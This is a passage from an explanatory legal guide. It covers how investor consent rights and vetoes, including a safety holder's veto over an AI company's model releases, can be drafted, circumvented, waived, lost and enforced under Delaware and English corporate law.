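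By then, though, BRP had weakened the rights. After the lawsuit began, it arranged for its independent directors to act without consent if they unanimously and in good faith thought the action was best for the company and its stockholders. Goosehead, the insurance business in *Dollens*, settled on similar terms. Its board can act without consent if it reasonably determines that its duties to the company require this, but it must usually give the holders notice and a hearing first. NVCA responded to the 2024 ruling by making several promises in its model investors' rights agreement subject to the board's duties, according to *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling*.

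A safety holder should be wary of an exception like this. If Tern's directors can overrule a refusal whenever they reasonably decide that their duties require a launch, the holder's right is closer to a right to be heard than to a veto, though the holder could still sue over whether the decision was reasonable.

### How English law differs

In English law, the board's power to manage usually comes from the company's articles of association, not from statute, so a veto doesn't conflict with a statutory rule like section 141(a). Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a director also doesn't breach the duty of independent judgment by following an agreement, properly made by the company, that restricts the directors' future discretion.

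English courts object when a company promises not to use a power that Parliament gave it. The leading case, *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992), concerned a brick company in Northern Ireland whose shareholders were four executives and a bank. The shareholders and the company had signed an agreement that nobody would create or issue new share capital without everyone's written consent. Years later the board proposed raising the share capital from £1,000 to £4 million, and Russell, one of the executives, sued.

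The House of Lords held that the company's own promise had no force, because a statute gave it the power to increase its capital. But the shareholders could validly promise each other how they would vote, and Russell could enforce those promises against the others. The promises bind only the people who made them, so anyone who buys shares later has to sign the agreement too.

Russell's victory is of limited help to a safety holder. The increase in share capital went to a shareholder vote, so promises about voting were enough to stop it, but shareholders don't normally vote on an AI release. The holder would therefore want a promise from the company itself. *Russell* probably doesn't prevent one, because releasing a model isn't a special power that companies legislation confers.

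A veto in an English company's articles is better protected by default than one in a Delaware charter. Amending the articles takes 75% of the votes cast, so Tern's fund could block any amendment with its 30%. If the veto is a class right, the company also needs consent from the holders of three quarters of that class, unless the articles set a different procedure. In a 1986 case between two Cumbrian newspaper companies, the court extended this protection to rights that the articles gave to one shareholder, even though its shares were otherwise ordinary.

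Articles can also entrench a provision, which means that shareholders can change it only on stricter terms, such as with a non-profit's agreement. All the members acting together can still remove it, so the non-profit needs at least one share to be a member and block the removal.

### Three possible safety holders

Suppose Tern, still a Delaware company, wants to give a release veto to its venture fund, to a non-profit that will own one share, or to an outside institute that will own none. The table shows who would have to agree before Tern could remove the veto, assuming that any charter veto for the fund or non-profit is attached to a class of stock and that each contract can change only if both sides agree.

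| Safety holder | Does section 122(18) cover a contract with it? | To remove the right from the charter | To remove the right from a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Yes | The board, a majority of all stock and a majority of the preferred stock | The company and the fund |
| Non-profit with one share | Yes | The board, a majority of all stock and the non-profit | The company and the non-profit |
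| Institute with no stock | No | The board and a majority of all stock | The company and the institute, though a stockholder could also challenge it in court |

A veto written into the charter is secure only while the fund holds most of the preferred stock, because a later investor with a larger holding could help the founders delete it. A contract between the company and the fund alone avoids this problem, but the two can then agree to drop the veto without a stockholder vote.

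The non-profit would be better off with its own class of stock, a golden share. Section 151 sets no minimum size or value for the class, and if the non-profit withholds its class vote, the founders can't use their 60% to replace it. Anthropic also gives a mission body power through a special class, its Class T stock, which a trust uses to elect directors.

Other charter terms could still defeat the veto. A charter can remove a class's right to vote on increasing its number of authorised shares. If Tern's charter did that, the founders could authorise nine more shares of the class, have the board issue them to friends, and outvote the non-profit nine to one. The charter should therefore fix the class at one share and require the non-profit's consent to any increase. It also shouldn't let Tern redeem the share, since the board could then remove the veto by buying the share back.

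The institute has the weakest position. It isn't a stockholder, so Tern would have to rely on its general power to contract under section 122(13), which lacks the words that override section 141(a). A stockholder who wanted the release could ask a court to set the veto aside. Under the 2024 test, the result might depend on what else was in the contract. If the institute tests Tern's models for a fee and Tern promises not to release one until the tests are finished, the contract looks like an ordinary commercial deal. If the contract only lets the institute refuse releases, it looks much more like a substantial internal restriction on the board. The veto would probably be voidable, so it would stand until somebody challenged it successfully. After about three years, a facial challenge might well be too late.

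The simplest repair is for Tern to sell the institute a share and sign the agreement with it as a stockholder. If the institute can't own stock, perhaps because its funders forbid it, the venture fund could sign instead and name the institute as the body whose approval Tern needs, which the section's wording appears to allow. The agreement would also have to stop the fund and Tern from removing the institute later, and let the institute enforce that promise itself.

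## Which acts trigger a consent right, and how have companies avoided it?

A valid veto can still fail if the company reaches the same result through an act that the clause doesn't cover. Delaware companies have done this for decades, mostly to investors who had vetoes over changes to their stock, and courts have often allowed it. The outcome of several of these disputes depended on a few words in the clause.

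### How Delaware courts read a veto

Any right that sets preferred stock apart from common stock must appear in the charter expressly and clearly, and courts won't presume one. In practice, if the text doesn't clearly forbid an act, the company may do it. Lawyers call this strict construction. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court disapproved of that label because courts interpret a charter like any other contract, but it still required these rights to be stated clearly.

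Holding a different kind of share doesn't exempt a safety holder from this rule. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same approach to a clause that protected common stockholders, and cited a 2022 case that applied it to a limited liability company.

Clear wording matters even more because of a second doctrine, independent legal significance. Delaware's company statute offers several procedures that can produce the same result. If a company properly follows one of them, it doesn't matter that another would have required more votes or barred the result.

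The Delaware Supreme Court's *Hariton v. Arco Electronics, Inc* (1963) is a standard example. Arco sold all its assets to Loral for 283,000 Loral shares, then dissolved and gave the shares to its own stockholders. The stockholders ended up owning part of Loral, as they would have after a merger. But the asset sale gave dissenters no right to an appraisal, which a merger would have allowed and in which a court values their shares and they take cash. The court agreed that the result was the same as a merger but upheld the deal because the two procedures were "of equal dignity" and companies could choose either.

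In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a charter amendment that cancelled preferred shareholders' unpaid dividends, but in 1940 it let a company cancel such dividends through a merger.

Judges defend the doctrine as predictable, because everyone can tell from the text which vote a deal needs. The doctrine settles only whether the company had the legal power to act. A stockholder can still argue that the directors used that power unfairly, which is a separate claim that usually takes longer to resolve.

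### The words that separated Avatex from Warner

In 1989 Time was taking over Warner Communications. It had bought about half of Warner's common stock at $70 a share and planned to get the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. Through a company it controlled, Chris-Craft Industries held all 15.2 million shares of Warner's Series B preferred stock. The merger would replace those shares with a new Time preferred stock, and both sides accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that the swap would hurt Chris-Craft.

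In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), Chancellor Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Chris-Craft could not veto Warner's merger. Chris-Craft's clause covered harmful changes to Warner's charter, but the merger would change the charter only to remove a stock that no longer existed. The harm came from the swap of the preferred stock, which the merger statute allowed Warner to make without a separate vote of the preferred holders.

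Allen also noticed that another clause gave Series B a vote on mergers that left it ranking below other stock. Drafters who had written that limited veto seemed unlikely to have hidden a much wider one elsewhere.

Nine years later Avatex, a company in poor financial health, created an empty subsidiary called Xetava. The next day it announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the name Avatex. The preferred holders would lose their special rights and receive about 73% of the common stock. They complained that all the company's remaining value already belonged to them, and this time they won.

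| | Warner's Series B | Avatex's First Series |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that need consent | To "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision | "Amendment, alteration or repeal" of any charter provision |
| Routes named | None | "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" |
| Harm required | Adverse | Material and adverse |
| Consent needed | Two thirds of the series | Two thirds of the series |
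| Vote on the merger? | No | Yes |

The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that the merger would repeal Avatex's charter, because the charter would lose all effect when the company disappeared. The word "consolidation" supported this reading, because every company in a consolidation disappears into a new one. The drafters must therefore have meant to cover the loss of a charter as well as amendments to it.

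Time's merger was a real acquisition, while Avatex's was a reshuffle aimed at the preferred stock. But the court refused to consider the economic substance of either deal and relied only on the added phrase. Avatex had another preferred stock, Series A, whose clause covered charter changes without mentioning mergers. The plaintiffs conceded that Series A holders had no vote on the same deal under that clause.

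Adding only "or otherwise" isn't enough to give investors a vote on a merger. In a 1992 case, preferred holders had a vote on changes made "by amendment" to the charter "or otherwise", but the court held that this didn't cover a merger that cashed them out.

Even the successful Avatex wording would leave a gap for a safety holder. The Avatex investors accepted that they would have no vote on a merger that cashed them out. A venture fund might accept that because it would at least get some money, but a non-profit with a single golden share could lose its veto over AI releases and receive only a dollar. To prevent this, the non-profit would need the broadest form that the court described, a vote on any merger.

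### A clause that half worked

The venture fund Benchmark put $25 million into Juniper Financial, a credit card company, in 2000. A Canadian bank, CIBC, invested $145 million the next year and took control. By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million. Only CIBC would provide it, and it wanted stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's in return. Juniper's charter barred it from authorising or issuing such stock without the early investors' consent.

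According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Juniper first considered amending its charter, but realised that the early investors could block this and designed a merger instead. It set up an empty subsidiary and merged it into Juniper, which survived with a new charter. That charter authorised the senior stock and cut the early investors' first claim on liquidation proceeds from about $115 million to $15 million. Once CIBC bought the new stock, the early investors' share of the company would fall from roughly 29% to 7%.

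The early investors could veto a merger of Juniper *into* another company, but here the other company merged into Juniper.

Benchmark asked for an injunction to stop the deal. Vice Chancellor Noble found Benchmark's reading of the clause on senior stock "appealing and rational" but rejected part of it. Juniper would authorise the new stock through the merger, and the clause didn't mention mergers, so Benchmark probably had no vote on that step. But Juniper would issue the stock afterwards under an ordinary purchase agreement, and the clause plainly covered that. The judge rejected Juniper's argument that "issue" meant something like "authorise".

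Benchmark lost anyway. CIBC had enough votes to waive the veto unless the waiver would reduce the early investors' "financial or economic rights". The judge thought that phrase could be read broadly or narrowly. Benchmark needed the broad reading and hadn't shown that it was likely to win. The judge also worried that Juniper would fall short of its regulators' capital standards within weeks if he stopped the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

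A clause that names mergers should therefore cover both directions. It is just as important to check who else can waive the veto.

The part that Benchmark won is encouraging for a release veto. Issuing the stock involved no merger, so the judge gave the verb its plain meaning. A court would probably read "release" the same way, because Delaware's company statute has no special procedure for releasing an AI model. Mergers are a greater threat to the veto's survival, as in the Kestrel Two example.

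### Moving to Nevada

In 2024 The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, wanted to move its legal home from Delaware to Nevada. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49% of the votes. The charter required a two-thirds vote to amend or repeal certain articles, or to adopt anything inconsistent with them, and the planned Nevada charter was inconsistent with some of them.

The company chose a procedure called conversion, which turns a Delaware company directly into a company of another state and by default needs only a simple majority. Green therefore needed a little over 1% of the votes from other stockholders, instead of the almost 18% he would have needed under the two-thirds rule.

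A stockholder, Stephen Gunderson, sued and lost. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that the two-thirds clause followed the language of the statute on charter amendments and covered only those amendments. Another clause in the same charter covered mergers and "any other transaction" with a substantially similar effect on stockholders, so the drafters knew how to write more broadly. Gunderson's lawyer had also conceded that the company could have moved by merger without a two-thirds vote, which left little reason to treat a conversion differently. Nobody appealed, and the company moved to Nevada, according to the law firm Morris James (2025).

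Until 2022 a conversion needed the consent of every share, including non-voting shares, so drafters had no reason to guard against one. When the legislature lowered the requirement to a majority, it extended existing restrictions on mergers to conversions. This protects only companies incorporated before 1 August 2022, so a newer AI company needs to name conversions in its charter.

*AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, applies the case to AI companies that require a larger vote to change their stated mission. Unless that requirement is carefully drafted, the board could get around it by merging the company or moving it to another state.

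Broad wording sometimes works. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a clause covering any "sale, lease or other disposition" of a company's assets was broader than the statute, which covers a "sale, lease or exchange". A catch-all is less reliable. In 2013 the same court held that "merger, business combination, or similar transaction" didn't cover the game company Activision's purchase of a shell company that held 38% of Activision's stock.

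Some charters include a "no impairment" clause, a general promise not to circumvent the charter's specific terms. NVCA warns that Delaware courts read these clauses narrowly, and that the clauses can still give disgruntled minority investors something to sue over. The holder of a safety veto would be unwise to rely on one instead of a list of the specific ways a company could avoid the veto.

### Subsidiaries, parents and outsiders

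Even a clause that names subsidiaries can leave a gap. In Fletcher v. ION, which Vice Chancellor Strine decided in 2011, the veto covered stock sold *by* a subsidiary, but the parent itself sold the subsidiary's stock.

A company can also try to avoid a consent right by adding a parent company. In 1999 UPS reorganised by having its stockholders exchange their shares for shares in a new parent, which had a different charter. The old charter required a large majority to amend or delete one of its provisions. A judge held that this requirement didn't apply, partly because the old charter remained in place, unchanged, at the subsidiary.

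If the AI company Tern did the same, the venture fund's veto might survive in the old charter while the new parent released the models. Mergers of equals can use a similar structure, in which a new company acquires both businesses. Gunderson Dettmer's *Private Company Mergers of Equals* (2025) notes that this can avoid triggering change-of-control clauses in the businesses' commercial contracts.

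The usual answer is to write the consent right so that it covers affiliates, a term that normally includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies under the same control. This can work. The hedge fund Xerion had vetoes over Red Leaf Resources' dealings with or for the benefit of directors, officers or their affiliates, and over any change to the company's "business or business plan". Morris James' *Chancery Enforces Preferred Stock Consent Rights* reports that the court found violations of both.

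But an affiliate that never agreed to Tern's charter isn't bound by it, so the clause has to restrict Tern itself. For example, it could bar Tern from handing a model to any affiliate that hasn't accepted the same veto.

The other party to the deal may be an outsider rather than an affiliate. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from the AI start-up Windsurf. *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (Walker, 2025) describes this as a way to get a start-up's people and product without the regulatory scrutiny of a real acquisition. *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (Fortune, 2025) compares it with Microsoft's earlier deal for Inflection's staff and Amazon's for Adept's.

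A veto over mergers and asset sales may not cover a deal in which another company licenses the technology and hires the staff. According to EquityZen, charters have begun to treat a major technology licence or transfer of staff as a sale of the company. A veto over model releases would also need to cover licences, because a licensee could release the model.

### One project in several steps

If a company splits a project to stay below a threshold, a court might not add the parts together on its own initiative. Hariton conceded that Arco's sale and dissolution would each have been legal if the company had done them separately, and the Delaware Supreme Court thought this showed his case was weak. In Benchmark, the judge assessed the merger and the stock issue separately, although Juniper had planned them as a single financing. Neither case involved a threshold, but a company that had split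 a large contract in two would surely cite both.

The order of events can let a company avoid even a well-worded consent right. In a 2012 case, the charter of Mary's Gone Crackers, a food company, included the Avatex phrase about mergers. Preferred stock was converted to common stock under a right already in the charter, and the company then amended the charter. The court treated the conversion and the amendment as independent events, and held that using an existing right didn't alter anyone's rights. Nobody else should therefore be able to convert a safety holder's share.

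The one contrary decision is a 2007 partnership case, in which a judge applied a tax-law doctrine that treats linked steps as one transaction, and so considered a new partnership agreement and a merger as a single deal. The investors still lost, because even the combined deal didn't require the unanimous vote they wanted. The Delaware Court of Chancery later limited the decision to its facts.

So the clause itself has to require that separate transactions be added together. Suppose Kestrel, the lock company, needs its fund's consent to sell more than 1,000 electronic locks. It sells 900 to one chain of shops in March and 900 to another in April. NVCA's phrase "series of related transactions" might cover both sales, but Kestrel could argue that two orders from two customers aren't related. If the clause counted all sales over twelve months, including those by affiliates, Kestrel would need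 consent for the April sale.

It would still let the first thousand locks go out. That may be acceptable for locks, but not for a model whose weights the company publishes, because anyone who downloads them once can make unlimited copies.

### Words that leave room for argument

Net Lawman's *Reserved matters in a shareholders agreement*, a guide from an English seller of legal templates, warns that the words "material", "significant" and "substantial" are subjective and may be hard to enforce. It also warns that it can be hard to tell at the time whether a decision is "outside the ordinary course of business" and so subject to a veto.

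The courts in Warner and Avatex each assumed that the merger would harm the preferred holders, so neither had to decide how much harm is enough to trigger a consent right. In an ordinary dispute, the holder would have to prove the harm.

Ambiguity also tends to hurt the holder, as Benchmark found with "financial or economic rights". The exception is that courts will, as a last resort, favour the investor if the company drafted a term that is hopelessly unclear and could mislead a reasonable investor. Benchmark couldn't use this exception because it had helped to negotiate the charter, and a safety holder that negotiates its own veto would probably be in the same position.

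A release clause that covered any model with "materially greater" capabilities would have the same problems. Variant recommends a trigger that a court can check, such as a defined risk threshold. That is better, though a precise threshold also lets the company avoid the consent right by stopping just below it.

### A clause that catches too much

If a safety holder responded to these cases by demanding a veto over "any change to any model that outsiders can use", and Tern updated its models every week, the holder would receive about fifty requests a year, nearly all of them harmless. It could study each request and delay routine repairs, or start signing them without reading them.

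The second seems more likely. Each delay would cost Tern money and lose the holder goodwill. Before long, Tern might stop asking about small updates and the holder might stop complaining. By the time Tern wanted to release a dangerous model, both sides would be used to ignoring the clause.

Net Lawman describes reserved matters as usually exceptional decisions that don't need a quick answer, and warns that a badly drafted item can give someone unintended leverage over a different issue. A holder with a veto over every update could refuse a security fix until Tern conceded something unrelated. In a contract outside section 122(18), a veto that broad would also be easier to challenge, as the Moelis case showed.

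The companies in these cases mostly avoided needing consent because a clause didn't cover one way of carrying out a protected act, such as a merger or a conversion. A longer list of protected acts wouldn't have stopped them. Kestrel's fund would do better with a veto over one act, the first sale of a new electronic lock, whether the seller is Kestrel, its parent, a sister company or a licensee.

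## How is consent given, bargained for, waived or lost?

Kestrel, the bicycle lock company, wants to borrow $3 million to make its electronic lock, and its charter requires the fund's consent to any debt above $2 million. The board first approves the loan on condition that the fund consents. Kestrel's lawyer then emails the fund the bank's terms and a one-page consent to sign.

Under NVCA's model charter, the company needs the consent before it acts, but the clause doesn't specify what the company must send with its request or how long the holder has to answer. The charter entitles preferred holders to at least ten days' notice of some events, such as a sale of the company, but not of a loan. The fund might therefore get the request on Monday for a loan due to be signed on Friday.

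The fund asks for a cash forecast, decides that $3 million is too much and offers to approve a loan of $2.5 million. Kestrel accepts, the lawyer changes the amount on the page, a partner at the fund signs it, and the bank gets a copy. The page should name the lender, the amount and a date by which Kestrel must take the loan, or the two sides may later disagree about what the fund approved. If the bank then offers $4 million, Kestrel has to ask the fund again.

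If the fund never replies, Kestrel has no consent, because the model charter requires a written consent or a vote. Some shareholders' agreements instead treat a holder as having agreed if it doesn't object within a set period, such as ten business days. The difference would matter a lot to a safety holder, because a company that needs an explicit yes has to send enough information to get one, while a company that can rely on silence has a reason to send a large volume of test results just before a holiday, when the holder may not have time to review them.

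### What a signature is worth

Kestrel's fund signed in return for a smaller loan, but it could have asked for something else. The best evidence on what people get for not blocking a deal comes from sales of start-ups, although in those sales the preferred shareholders mostly paid for other people's cooperation rather than being paid for their own.

A venture fund that wants to sell a company may still need the vote of a director it didn't appoint, or a separate vote of the common stock. The founders and employees who hold that stock may have no reason to approve the sale, because the preferred stock's liquidation preference, its first claim on the sale price, can leave them with nothing.

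Broughman and Fried (2010), in *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms*, studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004 for an average of $55 million. In 31 of them, the liquidation preferences exceeded the sale price. The venture capital funds gave up money to the common holders in only 11 sales. The average payment in those 11 was $3.7 million, about 11% of the funds' entitlement, and the largest was $10 million. Across all 50 companies, the funds gave up an average of 2.3%.

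Kestrel's fund has a $10 million first claim. If it needed a founder's vote to sell the company and paid the average rate for those 11 sales, it would give up about $1.1 million.

The payments were larger where the common holders had more power, which suggests that the funds were not paying only out of generosity or to protect their reputation with other founders. Broughman and Fried estimated that, other things equal, the payment was about $1.5 million larger when the funds lacked a board majority, and about $1.6 million larger when the company was incorporated in California, where the law protects common holders somewhat better than in Delaware.

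Managers can also hold up a sale without a formal veto, for instance by refusing to work for the buyer. *Carrots and Sticks* (Broughman and Fried, 2013) reports a higher cost for the same 50 sales because it includes bonuses to executives. Sixteen companies paid such bonuses, averaging $1.63 million. In 45% of the sales, executives or common holders received something extra, worth 9% of the deal on average. Some funds used threats instead, such as threatening to blacklist a founder, but rarely openly.

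The sample is small, comes from one region just after the dot-com crash, and includes only companies whose founders or executives agreed to share their data. It covers only completed sales, so it omits any deal that someone blocked. Common holders did not give up money to win the funds' agreement in any of the 50 sales. The study therefore shows that blocking power can fetch a price, usually a modest one, but it doesn't measure the price of a protective provision.

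These bargains were also fairly easy to strike because both sides wanted money and could split it. The holder of a safety veto would more naturally ask for another month of testing or a release to fewer users. Whether it should be allowed to take payment at all is a separate question.

### When neither side will move

A protective provision normally has no tie-breaker, so if the fund refuses the loan, Kestrel doesn't borrow. Many joint-venture agreements include a deadlock procedure, because the partners may otherwise both have to keep funding a business that can't make decisions.

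Suppose Kestrel's joint venture with the electric bicycle maker is worth $20 million. Kestrel owns 70% and wants the venture to launch an electronic lock. The bicycle maker owns 30% and refuses.

The usual first step is escalation, in which the two chief executives get perhaps thirty days to settle the matter. Neither side gains a new right, so the advantage lies with whoever can wait longer. Here that is probably the bicycle maker, which can keep selling bicycles while the venture's tooling stands idle. The chief executives can also trade concessions on other matters between their companies. That helps in a dispute about the price of steel, but it also creates a risk that one of them will drop a safety objection in return for a discount.

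The agreement may instead send the question to an expert. This works best when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a cheap radio can open the lock. Neither partner will then settle for much less than it expects the expert to give it, so the side with the better evidence gains power, as does whoever writes the question. "Can a cheap radio open this lock?" and "Is this lock as secure as its competitors?" might lead to opposite decisions about the same lock. The bicycle maker gives up its veto on any question the expert decides.

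Under a "Russian roulette" buy-out clause, one partner names a price and the other must either sell or buy at that price. In theory this produces a fair offer, since the partner naming the price doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling. A fair price for the venture would be $200,000 per percentage point. Suppose Kestrel names $120,000. The bicycle maker can sell its 30%, worth $6 million, for $3.6 million, or buy Kestrel's 70%, worth $14 million, for $8.4 million. If Kestrel knows that the bicycle maker doesn't have the cash to buy, and so must sell, it can get the stake cheaply. The clause favours the richer partner, and a poorer one may drop its objection to avoid triggering it.

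A one-way option gives only one side the right to force a sale. With a call option, Kestrel could buy out the bicycle maker if it refused consent, so the bicycle maker could use its veto only if it were prepared to leave. With a put option, the bicycle maker could force Kestrel to buy its stake, and Kestrel might give way on the lock if it couldn't raise $6 million.

A call option over a non-profit's golden share would defeat a release veto, as would a right to redeem the share. Referring a dispute to an expert looks more suitable, at least for the factual part, but the non-profit would then depend on the expert's competence and on how the question is worded.

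### Who really holds the veto

As with Kestrel's second fund, new investors can take over a veto, and how soon they can do so depends on the threshold for consent. Suppose the venture fund that invested in Tern, the AI company, cares about safety and owns all 6 million shares of Series A, Tern's first preferred stock. Tern then sells three more series to other investors, and all the preferred shareholders vote together on a release.

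| Latest series sold | Fund's shares | Other investors' shares | Fund's part of the preferred | Can the fund block alone if consent takes more than half? | Can it if consent takes at least two thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 million | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6 million | 4 million | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 6 million | 9 million | 40% | No | Yes |
| D | 6 million | 12 million | 33.3% | No | No |

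After Series C, the other investors hold 9 million of 15 million shares, so under a simple majority they can consent to a release that the fund opposes. Under a two-thirds threshold, they would need 10 million shares and therefore the fund's support. After Series D, they hold exactly two thirds and can meet even that threshold without the fund. A high threshold helps a holder block a release but makes consent harder to grant. After Series B, the fund could approve a release alone under the majority rule, but it would need the other investor under the two-thirds rule.

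The fund could probably have refused consent to the series through which it lost its veto. But it might have felt it had little choice, because a company that can't raise money may not survive.

Investors do give up rights under this kind of pressure. The 50 companies in Broughman and Fried's sample held 78 financing rounds after their first, and in 13 of those, earlier investors lost some or all of their liquidation preferences. Seven of those 13 were among the 15 fourth and fifth rounds. Liquidation preferences are rights to money rather than vetoes, but a new investor could demand the end of a release veto in the same way.

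Even with a separate vote for Series A, the fund would still have to guard against waiver and conversion.

### Waiver and conversion

A waiver sets a right aside, perhaps for one transaction, but leaves it in the charter. Under NVCA's model, the holders who could vote to amend a right can also waive it on behalf of everyone who has it. This stops an investor with 2% of the stock from blocking a financing. It also means that a small holder who votes against a waiver that passes still loses the protection, as nearly happened to Benchmark at Juniper.

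The alternative is to require every affected holder to agree. Spanish Broadcasting System, a radio and television company, required unanimous consent to waive the consequences of unpaid dividends on its preferred stock. A judge later remarked that this consent might have been hard to get. For a veto with one intended holder, it is simpler to require that holder's signature on any waiver.

Conversion is more drastic, because it turns preferred stock into common stock and so ends the vetoes attached to it. Greenmont, an investor in the food company Mary's Gone Crackers, lost its veto this way. It owned 7.4 million shares of Series B, whose holders had a separate veto over twelve kinds of action, including any charter amendment. But another clause let the holders of 51% of all the preferred stock, counting Series A and B together, convert every preferred share.

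The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc* (2012) gives the authorised number of shares in each series. If the company had issued them all, Greenmont would have held about 60% of Series B, enough to block any of the twelve actions on its own. But it would have held only 27% of the combined preferred stock, and Series A holders, with 55%, could have forced a conversion without any Series B votes.

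On 8 February 2012 the company began asking for consents, but only from holders who had indicated they would support a conversion. It didn't ask Greenmont. By 17 February it had the 51% it needed, and later that day the board amended the charter to remove the preferred stock's terms. Greenmont sued three days later.

One of the twelve items covered any action that "alters or changes" Series B's rights, and Greenmont argued that eliminating those rights did so. Vice Chancellor Parsons disagreed because the conversion used a right the charter already contained. He added that the drafters had repeated another of the charter's voting rules in the list and could have done the same for conversion. After the conversion, no Series B shares remained to vote on the amendment. He conceded that Greenmont's reading made sense but thought the charter's language ruled it out.

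Greenmont needed its list of reserved matters to include the conversion of Series B, and a safety holder would need its list to include the conversion of its own share.

A holder can also lose its preferred stock by failing to invest in a later financing, under an optional "pay-to-play" clause in NVCA's model. The company gives each preferred holder at least ten days' notice and a chance to buy its proportional part of the new stock. If a holder doesn't buy enough, some or all of its preferred stock becomes common stock. Investors use the clause to discourage one another from skipping a difficult round. A non-profit would probably have no money to invest, so it would need an exemption.

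### Shrinking below the line

Many vetoes end when a holding falls below a stated size, which lawyers call a fall-away. Under the model charter, the size is the number of preferred shares still outstanding, so issuing more stock can't by itself trigger the fall-away. A contract might instead require the fund to own at least 20% of the company. If the fund has 6 million of Tern's 20 million shares, it starts with 30%. Once Tern has issued more than 10 million new shares to others, the fund falls below 20% and loses its veto, even though it has sold no shares.

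For a safety holder, the test should be whether it still holds its one share. (A change in who runs the non-profit is a separate danger, because new people could use the veto differently without touching the share.)

### The day the company goes public

A successful company often ends its investors' vetoes by listing on a stock exchange. Under NVCA's model, all the preferred stock converts automatically just before the company completes a public offering that meets agreed conditions, such as a minimum share price and a minimum amount raised. The special voting rights end then, and the company doesn't have to warn the holders. The requisite holders can also vote to convert at any other time, which lets them accommodate an offering that misses the conditions.

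Some companies list their existing shares without selling new ones through underwriters. According to Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024), the model documents now include an option to treat such a direct listing like a public offering, so it can trigger conversion too.

Leaving out the automatic conversion might not be enough. Broughman and Fried explain that preferred shares almost never survive a public offering, even when no contract requires conversion, because the market resists them. Venture funds can usually accept this because they get shares they can eventually sell, and they push for an offering only when the common stock is worth more to them than their preferences.

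A safety holder gets no such compensation, and it would lose its veto just as the company gained thousands of new stockholders who may want faster releases. So its share should belong to a separate class that the conversion clause doesn't cover. Tern would then have to disclose the veto to buyers of its stock, and might have to accept a lower price.

### Saying nothing

A holder can lose the ability to enforce a protective clause by staying quiet, even if it keeps its shares and the clause remains in place. The leading example is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc., et al. v. Spanish Broadcasting System, Inc* (2014). Lehman, the parent company of the failed investment bank, owned about 38% of a series of Spanish Broadcasting's preferred stock, and the fund manager T. Rowe Price owned about 14%. If dividends went unpaid for four consecutive quarters, the preferred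 holders could elect two directors and the company could not take on certain new debt.

In 2009 the company started skipping dividends, and it was soon paying only one a year. The investors later argued that this had triggered their rights by July 2010 at the latest, because some dividends had stayed unpaid for four quarters. The company thought the rights arose only if it missed four payments in a row. In May 2011 it announced that it would borrow $8 million to buy a Houston television station, and it completed the deal almost three months later. In January 2012 it announced $275 million of new notes, which it issued eleven days later. Neither investor objected. Lehman sued in February 2013, and T. Rowe Price followed in June.

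Vice Chancellor Glasscock didn't decide who was right about the dividends. He held that even if the debt had broken the terms, the investors had acquiesced in it. Under his test, the company had to show that:

- the investors stayed silent while knowing their rights;
- they knew or should have expected that the company would rely on their silence;
- the company knew of the silence and relied on it to its own detriment.

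Both investors said they hadn't realised at the time that their rights had been triggered. Staff at Lehman had believed through much of 2012 that the company was paying its dividends in extra stock, an option that had expired in 2008. The judge treated both investors as knowing anyway, because the terms and the missed dividends were public and their stakes were large. He reasoned that if they had objected in time, the company could have sought consent, dropped the borrowing or first asked a court to settle what the clause meant.

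In *Lehman Brothers Holdings, Inc. v. Spanish Broadcasting System, Inc* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court found no error in a ruling that acquiescence barred investors' claim over debt. Laches did not bar the claim, because the investors wanted damages and had sued within the usual three years.

Glasscock said the result might differ for an investor with a small stake, whom nobody would expect to watch the company closely. A safety holder shouldn't count on this, even if it owns only one share, because it holds that share in order to watch releases.

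The holder has one advantage over Lehman, because Spanish Broadcasting announced its borrowing in advance, whereas an AI company can announce and release a model at the same time. If Tern does that without asking for consent, it can hardly claim to have relied on the holder's earlier silence. But if the holder then says nothing and Tern releases the next two models in the same way, Tern has a much better argument that it relied on that silence. The holder should object in writing the first time, even if the model seems harmless.

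## What can a court do when a company acts without consent?

Suppose Kestrel's charter now gives the fund a veto over the first sale of an electronic lock. The fund has refused consent, and the founders plan to sell the lock anyway. The fund can sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where it would first ask a judge to stop the sale. If the sale had already happened, it would ask for an order undoing the sale, then for a declaration that the sale was void, and finally for money.

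| What the fund asks for | What it has to show | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary restraining order, which freezes matters for a short time | A plausible claim, harm that money could not repair, and that waiting would do more harm than the order | Days |
| A preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial | The same, but with a claim that will probably succeed | Several weeks to a few months |
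| Rescission, an order that reverses the act | A breach, and a practical way to put everyone back where they were | Until trial, often a year or more |
| A declaration that the act is void | That a statute, the charter or a contract makes it void | Until trial, or sooner if the documents settle the question |
| Damages | A breach, and a loss that the fund can prove with reasonable certainty | Until trial, often a year or more |

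These waits are typical, not fixed. The court has held full trials within about three months when a large deal depended on the result.

"Irreparable" harm, meaning harm that money could not repair, is often the hardest part for an investor to show, because an investor mostly cares about money. The fund would also normally have to post a bond before getting an early injunction, to compensate Kestrel if the injunction turned out to be a mistake. A venture fund can usually afford the bond, but a non-profit with a single share might not be able to if it wants to delay an AI model that would earn its maker $50 million a month.

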